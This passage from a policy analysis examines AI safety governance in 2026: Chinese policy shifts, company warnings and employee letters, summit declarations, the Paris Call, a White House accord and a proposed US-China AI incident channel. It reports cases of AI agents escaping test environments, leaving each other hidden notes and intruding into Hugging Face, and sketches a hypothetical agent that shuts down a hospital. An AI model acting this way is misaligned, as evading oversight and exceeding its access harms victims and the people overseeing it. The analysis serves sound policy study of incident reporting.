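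Company practice has changed less. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the previous year. This measure is lenient, because a company counts even if it reported results for only one of several releases. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators still concentrate on political and other sensitive content.

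Incidents are the best explanation for some of the new wording. According to AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low risk in late 2025. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned of frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack production systems. TC260 used similar language two weeks later. That detail more likely came from an incident two months earlier than from a red line from 2024.

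The intrusion cannot explain the broader concern, because in May 2026 the regulator and two ministries had already named "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents. Xi then mentioned loss of control of AI in a speech at a Shanghai conference in July, apparently for the first time, as DigiChina's *Forum* noted. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported his attendance on July 17, four days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the intrusion. DigiChina's contributors doubted that Xi meant what safety researchers mean by "loss of control".

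The most likely explanation is that Chinese experts had put the general risks into official documents by 2025, and the events of 2026 made those risks concrete and more urgent. How much foreign contact contributed is unknown, because the same people read foreign papers, attend the dialogues and advise the drafters. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that academic debate had limited influence on Chinese policy. Interviews with the drafters, or a comparison of drafts from before and after an international meeting, could help isolate the effect of foreign contact.

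Much of the English-language evidence also comes from Concordia AI, which helped write the Singapore Consensus and has a representative on its steering committee. Concordia AI runs dialogues, which gives it a reason to find that China takes safety seriously, though its figures may well be right.

Incidents are also an unreliable way for governments to learn about AI risks. A serious incident in China could make Beijing more cautious about releasing models that anyone can download. But Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggested that Beijing might withhold what happened, judging by its behaviour over COVID-19. China's policy would then improve, but other governments would get less information.

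### Companies that warn about their own products

In Washington, a company influenced policy more than any expert panel did. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from public release, and began briefing the government about it. Until then, senior officials had mocked the concept of AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the briefings made the Trump administration take the subject more seriously. In the same discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributed the change in Beijing to the technology and to groups inside China.

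Policy changed as well as opinion. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the analyst Dean Ball, who called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system for frontier models. This is some of the clearest evidence in AI that information from a non-state participant changed a national decision with serious downsides. Scientists had warned for years that models would become capable of dangerous hacking, but Anthropic could point to an existing model that threatened American systems regardless of what China did.

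Company employees tried to influence the government directly three months later. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, workers at frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

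The signatories wanted Washington to back an international effort to build the tools needed for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI responded that the world would probably need to pace AI at some point and that it hoped to help, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the intrusion had already led OpenAI to pause its own training.

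These employees know things that outside scientists do not, such as how much of the research AI already does. They also work for companies that compete with each other. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but a rule that binds every company puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. Even a self-interested company therefore has a reason to prefer regulation to voluntary restraint, and everyone else has a reason to look closely at which rules the company wants.

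In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions react far too slowly to AI. In a September essay, he called for frontier development to slow down. He wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees, and checkpoints that would apply once a model showed certain dangerous abilities. But as Zhao pointed out, he also asked in that essay for measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China and limits on training models from a rival's outputs.

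In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposed a general pause.

These interventions changed the debate in Washington more than they changed policy. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the September call, so leading companies now publicly backed a slowdown. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks argued that Beijing had already rejected a slowdown and said of its promises, "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). The American and Chinese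 governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue, but they did not agree to a slowdown.

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to a December Axios report, *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some force, because a rich company can afford evaluators and paperwork that might put a small one out of business, and keeping chips from Chinese developers would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors. But capture does not explain the whole plan well, because a waiting period and a government veto over training would fall hardest on the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

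Kydd's reasoning implies that listeners should give more weight to a warning that harms the speaker's own interests. This applies more to Amodei's call for checks on his own company than to his call for restrictions on China. He made both in one essay, which made it easy for the Chinese government to reject both.

Two answers from Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun suggest that the ministry found it easier to agree about the dangers of AI when the question did not cast China as the threat. On September 14, a reporter asked him about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. He condemned threat narratives and "vicious competition", which *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) called a sharp rebuke. The next day, when he was asked about experts' fears of the technology itself, he called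 for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (PTI, 2026) reported. Two press conferences are thin evidence, however, and neither answer committed China to anything.

### Doubts about expert dialogue

Organisers tend to invite people who already agree with them, so a consensus may reflect the choice of participants more than the evidence. Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, sit on the 14-member steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and also had senior roles in the International AI Safety Report. Two of the Singapore document's three lead writers also worked on the report. Because of this overlap, a minister should not treat agreement between the two documents as independent confirmation.

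The report has a partial defence, because governments choose many of its reviewers and its contributors disagree with each other. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are well known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" and that talk of superintelligence misleads policymakers. A report can describe such disagreements, which a consensus statement has to leave out. The statements are therefore better evidence that rivals share a concern than evidence of how serious the danger is.

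A second complaint is that the experts do not speak for decision-makers. Official accounts of the main sessions at a major Chinese internet conference in late 2025 barely mentioned AI, and *AI Safety in China* concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks without the top leadership. Chinese experts also had to build their own counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the association has faced substantial obstacles at home.

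Experts can still influence policy before leaders take an interest, because someone has to draft the documents that leaders later approve. The Chinese participants are better placed to do this than the American ones. Two CAICT employees contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Zhou leads a drafting group, while most of the Americans came from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. Ideas agreed in Singapore may therefore reach the government more directly in China than in the United States.

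The last worry is that governments will use dialogue to spy or to play for time. Some supporters of talks more or less endorse using them to gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argued that talking to China offers a view of its successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and asked how the United States could otherwise exploit them, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can read such arguments too, and they have their own suspicion, voiced by a social media account linked to state television, that safety talks are another way to contain China.

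Learning about the other side is also the legitimate purpose of the talks, so participants have to choose what to share. Access to a powerful model reveals far more than published research does. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* reports that Anthropic refused Beijing's request for access to Mythos.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, doubts that China would keep robust commitments on AI safety. His doubt is a good reason to demand verification before accepting a limit on development, but a weaker reason to avoid unofficial talks. Playing for time would help a country only if it kept building while the other held back, and scientists who compare findings do not commit either country to slowing down.

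## Summits and coalitions: what changes as more participants join

Ministers and heads of government have made promises about AI risk, mostly at summits. The first summit, in Britain in 2023, brought together 28 countries and the European Union. By July 2026 every member of the United Nations could join official talks on AI, and in November 2026 companies signed a declaration alongside governments. The promises changed as participation grew, and whether they mattered depends on what governments did at home.

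### Six meetings compared

None of the results in this table is legally binding:

| Meeting | Who signed | US and China | Duty to share information | Deadline | Way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | None | None | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US only | None, but support for links between safety institutes | None for governments | None |
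| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China only | None | None | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations at first | Both | None | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody; all 193 UN members could take part | No signatures | None | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 to 9 governments, 9 or 10 companies | Neither | Voluntary promises on test results and warnings | None | Outside tests of models "where appropriate"; nobody checks the signatories |

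In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the United States, China and the other participants accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks and study them together. Each country would still make its own policy, and the declaration only encouraged developers to be open about dangerous capabilities.

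Six months later, the leaders of a smaller group of friendly governments met in Seoul. In a declaration published by the UK government, they backed the creation of AI safety institutes and of networks between them. A wider group of ministers signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. China attended that session but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, set the firmest deadline in Seoul by promising to publish safety plans before the next summit.

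In Paris in 2025, governments turned to jobs, energy and access to AI. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as released by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and agreed that a network of observatories on the job market was needed. Governments can exchange information through these observatories, but they won't learn from them whether a new model is dangerous. According to an analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, the signatories only "noted" the earlier voluntary commitments on safety, which in diplomatic language is much weaker than supporting them.

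Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security, ITPro reported in *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. ThePrint counted 60 signatories in *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025), while Reporters Without Borders counted 62 in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*.

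Both major powers endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Its seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contains voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities, but no concrete commitments. Endorsements later rose from 88 to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

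The General Assembly set up the UN Global Dialogue in 2025 as a place for governments to compare their policies, with the two chairs summarising the discussion. States that have never been invited to a summit can speak there, but participants don't have to promise anything.

### Did wider membership weaken the promises?

The two texts endorsed by the fewest governments went furthest on safety. The leaders in Seoul backed a network that now runs joint tests, and the signatories of the Paris Call made the most detailed promises about evaluation and warnings. The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories and required almost nothing of them. Downs and his co-authors describe a trade-off between the breadth and depth of agreements that would predict this pattern.

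Six texts cannot prove them right. If chance alone decided which two texts went furthest, they would be those of the two smallest groups one time in 15. Someone who could also choose which meetings to count, or how to measure a promise, would find such a pattern even more easily. The six texts are also not independent, because many of the same officials negotiated them, each time with the previous text at hand.

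Vague wording may also attract signatories, rather than result from having many of them, because governments don't sign texts they dislike. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi one in 2026, so a change of government doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the New Delhi text required nothing and, according to Vikaspedia's summary, stressed respect for national sovereignty, which made it acceptable to both the US and China.

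A statement from September 2026 complicates the pattern further, because its demands are stricter than the Paris Call's and more than twice as many governments endorsed it. The presidents and prime ministers who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) wanted testing before deployment to be mandatory, developers to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Finland and Norway launched the call with 22 endorsements, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

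But these leaders were mostly making demands of companies in other countries. The United States and China did not sign, and few of the signatories have a company that builds frontier models. A prime minister gives up little by asking for compulsory tests of foreign products. If Washington made the same demand, American companies would have to spend time and money on the tests, so the demand would be stronger evidence of what the government was prepared to do.

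### What the Paris Call could have changed in the summer of 2026

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on November 9. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to an international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). However, 16 companies had already made commitments at the Seoul summit.

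Two signatories published the Paris call under different titles and with different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The call stayed open to new signatories, which may explain the added governments but not the missing company.

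The Canadian version also omits verification from the list of areas where signatories urgently need results, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it. Ottawa may have published an earlier draft, but the omission matters because verification is the only item on the list that would let signatories find out whether the others were keeping their promises.

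The promises vary in strength. Signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. On incidents, the signatories say they are committed to early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information, and they will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

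Governments that sign the Call commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. If that commitment had existed in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes and only some of the company's employees knew, an employee could have told a foreign government. The information had no other way out of the company. However, the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, did not sign, and a Canadian or French channel might not protect an employee from an American employer. The employee would also have had to realise that the notes mattered, which OpenAI's own incident responders did not.

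The alarm of June 27 would have fallen within the Call's scope, because the signatories want to share early signals of serious harm as well as reports of the harm itself. This improves on the nuclear accident convention, whose threshold is based on harm. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, which would cover an unreleased prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

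The Call would have helped Australia less because it sets no deadline for reporting. OpenAI could have argued that its report of the breach there was timely, even though it spent weeks checking facts first. A common classification might have helped Australian officials understand the report. OpenAI has published its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to SecurityWeek, but a government that receives reports from five companies needs all of them to use the same categories.

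The signatories also left themselves considerable discretion. Whoever runs an evaluation decides which findings are sensitive, and developers support outside tests only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Developers acknowledged the danger that people will remove safeguards from models anyone can download, but the best of those models are Chinese, and no Chinese company signed.

### The invitation to China and the safety institutes

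Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley was controversial at home. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that a serious AI strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers, while his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. China attended and signed the declaration. On the second day, Sunak held a smaller session without China, in which friendly governments and leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models. China was therefore part of the general statement but not the practical work, a division the Network has kept.

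China's main AI initiatives of 2023 came before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have caused them. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August, and Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October. At the summit, however, a Chinese vice-minister accepted, in a joint text with the United States, that advanced AI might cause harm through "unintended issues of control". The Chinese standards committee TC260 published its first AI safety framework ten months later. Chinese officials who wanted to include such risks could have cited the text their government had already signed, though nobody has shown that they did.

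The safety institutes are better evidence that participation affects policy, because governments created similar bodies within a short time. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute. In London, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one. Japan followed in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November, six months after leaders meeting in Seoul endorsed such institutes.

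Some of this would have happened anyway. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI in the spring of 2023, months before the summit, and the institute grew out of it. President Biden had signed an executive order giving American agencies work on AI testing two days before Harris spoke. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had already put AI on governments' agendas. The summits probably had more influence on the timing and form of the institutes than on whether they were created. Ministers want something to announce when they meet foreign colleagues, and once two governments had set up institutes, others had a model to copy.

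International promises can take a long time to become national policy. Australia, for example, supported cooperation between AI safety institutes in Seoul in May 2024 but did not announce its own institute until November 2025.

Governments elected in 2024 then changed the institutes' purpose. Britain's Labour government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025. In June, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a mission centred on innovation and standards. Both institutes kept testing models. A summit may therefore have helped to create institutions that survived a change of government, but it could not keep their purpose from changing.

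### Hosts choose the subject

A new host can change the agenda without persuading anyone, because the host chooses the theme and writes the first draft. India's government had been subsidising access to computing power since 2024, and in November 2025 it decided against a separate AI law for the time being. Three months later, the New Delhi declaration made wider access to AI resources one of its pillars and contained no binding rules. India had put its existing policy into an international text, and the declaration did not lead it to adopt a new one.

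However, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* traced the move away from safety to the 2025 Paris summit, not to India. The organisers replaced "safety" in the event's title with "action", meaning the adoption of AI. India co-chaired that summit, so it may have influenced the change early. American politics may matter as much, because Trump had returned to office three weeks before the meeting.

The new agenda also did not satisfy everyone who had hoped for it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many participants wanted middle powers, countries such as Canada or India that are influential but do not lead in AI, to share control of the technology with a few American and Chinese companies. They left with mixed feelings after a week of many investment announcements but few binding commitments.

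France offers a rare comparison because the same president hosted meetings in the same city 21 months apart, with no presidential election in between. Dangerous models barely came up at Macron's February 2025 summit, but in November 2026 he was asking governments and companies to prepare for the loss of control over AI.

Macron called for stronger international regulation of AI on June 17, about a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, as DPA reported in *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). He was concerned then about the effect of AI on democratic societies. By late September, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had acted outside the limits of tests, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounted. These incidents may have changed which risks he wanted rules to address more than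 whether he wanted rules.

Companies had good access to Macron throughout. He made his June remarks at the G7 summit of wealthy democracies in Évian, where, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, he had taken the unprecedented step of inviting AI executives to lunch with the leaders. The G7 leaders, including Trump, adopted nine declarations there. None mentioned the Hiroshima process, the group's scheme for companies to report on how they manage AI risks, although ministers had updated it in May. Five months later Macron obtained a stronger and more detailed text on safety from a group that did not include the American government, which has the most influence over the companies concerned.

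### Foreign agreements as arguments at home

Leaders also use international statements in domestic politics. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed both the September call and the Paris Call. When reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leading role abroad, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A minister with no domestic law to cite could point to an international declaration instead.

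Critics can use the same declaration against the government. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Paris Call but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The Bonn summit that Putnam studied also helped people who already wanted a policy, but some of them were senior officials. In Canada, the demand comes from outside the government, and by the time of the Paris Call it had not produced a regulator with the powers Martin-Bariteau wants.

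Canada's spending is easier to explain by other motives. The government announced $1.6 billion for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, shortly before its autumn budget, and Carney said Canada would not wait for others to decide the future of AI. He had been promoting AI as a source of growth since at least June, when he launched a national strategy. Cohere also signed the Paris Call, so the Canadian government might have to enforce the safety promises of a company it has invested in.

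*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, describes the choice facing other middle powers. They can rely on American or Chinese models and become dependent, or avoid those models and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The *Blueprint* recommends that they pool their computing power to build competitive models of their own. A government that built such a model would no longer depend on OpenAI to learn what frontier systems can do, but it would also become another competitor in the race. A shared testing centre would give the same countries some independent knowledge without adding a competitor, though it would not improve their access to the technology.

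### Rival forums and the United Nations

Governments that dislike the terms of one forum can sometimes create another. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan for winning the AI race.

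The proposal changes the debate even for countries that never join. A Kenyan or Indonesian minister who wants cheaper access to AI can tell the United States that China is offering it, and an American official who wants to ignore multilateral talks has to consider who will lead them instead. This might help explain why the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to endorse the Paris one, although the New Delhi declaration's weak text is an equally good explanation.

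A second organisation could help or hurt information exchange. Chinese companies might report incidents to a body in Shanghai that they would not report to one in Paris. But if Chinese incidents went only to Shanghai and American ones only to Western governments, neither side would notice shared problems, such as the same kind of agent escaping from tests in both countries. Li emphasised development and access, so the organisation might collect few warnings unless its members agreed to a duty to report.

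The United Nations is the only forum where nearly every state already has a seat. In the September call, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders and their co-signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Nobody has said what the thresholds would be. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the same day and urged staff of AI laboratories and safety institutes to talk to the UN's scientific panel, which also released a brief on loss of control that day. The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global control of AI.

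On November 23 Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. This gave the UN talks a deadline, which none of the summit declarations has. But a secretary-general cannot impose one on governments, and his term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

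A year may be enough for part of the task. Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention within five months of Chernobyl. A similar convention for AI incidents would need agreed definitions and contact points, and the Paris Call and the September call both begin to provide these. Independent oversight is much harder, because inspectors would need access to companies in countries that have not agreed to admit them. The Security Council could order such access, but the United States and China could each veto the order.

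### Washington's accord with AI companies

While other governments negotiated with each other, the American government made a deal with AI companies. On September 29, a week after Trump's UN speech, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The executives agreed to "self-police". Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

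Within ten weeks, the accord nonetheless had deadlines. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of the six international meetings produced anything comparable from governments.

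The US government had fewer parties to satisfy, and it has more influence over them. It buys the companies' products, controls their exports and already reviews their strongest models before release. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call but accepted the December terms. The companies also had their own reasons to accept, since several of their leaders had called in September for a slower pace, and a voluntary accord may help them avoid a stricter law.

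Auditors chosen and paid by the companies may be reluctant to criticise them, and the value of the audits will depend on standards that do not exist yet. Other governments also might not learn what the auditors find. If an auditor discovered that a company's agents can leave their test environment, the finding could go to the company and perhaps to the White House. Canada or Japan would learn of it only if the company or the White House decided to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both agreements, but in Paris they promised to publish only findings that are not sensitive, and a working way for agents to escape would almost certainly count as sensitive.

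## The United States and China: what two rivals have agreed to tell each other

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. It is their only arrangement for warning Beijing about a dangerous AI system, which the White House accord does not require anyone to do. Each government gave the channel one sentence in its list of summit results.

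### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was more specific than anything they had agreed about AI before, but it did not require either country to tell the other anything new. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

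Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos in April 2026 gave both governments a new reason to talk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first suspected American hype, but then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese networks exposed.

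During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the strongest AI models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit listed aircraft, beef and poultry among the results and did not mention AI.

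The Americans made a more definite proposal on September 20, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although Beijing had most wanted to reopen that subject. China's first account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the proposal.

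Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published its results, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted. China's version appeared in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two match closely:

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
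| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents |

Neither government can now easily deny that it agreed to a channel. The different names matter little, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but it kept using its own.

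China's commerce ministry said that the AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations and that Bessent and He, who are in charge, had already held its first session in September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This gives the talks senior leaders who meet often. It also ties the talks to a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027, and they could end if the truce collapses. By contrast, the seismologists who designed the test-ban monitoring system had a mandate separate from the political negotiations, and they kept meeting after those negotiations stopped in 1980.

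The channel seems to have remained a plan. On October 3, a week after both governments had announced it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as a future proposal. Bessent was assuming that Beijing would agree, according to a summary of his interview in The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Most likely, the two governments had agreed to have a channel but not on how it would work.

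Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The presidents were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel still lacks

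The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. Bessent had told CNBC that he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. His examples were uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government.

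The choice of threshold would decide which warnings get sent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The original American proposal referred to national security. The table applies all three to events like those of 2026, supposing that an American agent was responsible and any outside victim was Chinese:

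| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test leave each other notes inside the developer's own systems | No | No | Probably not |
| An agent enters a government portal for health statistics | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |
| Hundreds of agents break into a company that hosts AI models | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| An agent shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

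None of these thresholds would have triggered a warning about the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other in May, the earliest sign of trouble. Unauthorised access is the easiest threshold to judge, but it could produce many alerts. OpenAI alone had notified dozens of organisations by late September, and a vice premier who received a call about each one would soon stop paying attention to them. Technical staff could handle routine alerts and pass only the most serious to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

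The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, according to The News International. If an American chatbot spread claims that Chinese censors forbid, Beijing might want to report it as an incident, while Washington would probably call it free speech.

Nobody has said who would staff the channel. Trade negotiators lead the dialogue, and few of them could judge a report about an escaped AI agent. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to run it, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, would add named contacts, a shared classification of incidents and emergency procedures. The published texts also set no deadline for sending a warning and do not require the recipient to act on it.

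What the two governments have agreed also leaves out companies, although companies will usually have the facts first. According to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc, American officials had intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The governments announced no such arrangement. Triolo argues that each country first needs its own rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

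### How an alert could fail

Suppose an American company starts testing an AI agent on a Monday. The agent escapes, and by Tuesday it is inside the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in western China. On Thursday afternoon, Chinese time, the computers shut down and the hospital turns patients away.

The company has to notice first. OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and a week would be too long here. Even if this company finds out on Wednesday morning, its lawyers may want to establish the facts before telling anyone. OpenAI spent weeks doing that before it wrote to the Australian government.

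If the company calls Washington at once, officials there have to decide whether the incident qualifies for an alert. The agent has broken in but has not yet harmed anyone. Under Triolo's trigger they should send the alert immediately, whereas a threshold based on harm would let them wait until the computers fail, when a warning can no longer prevent the damage.

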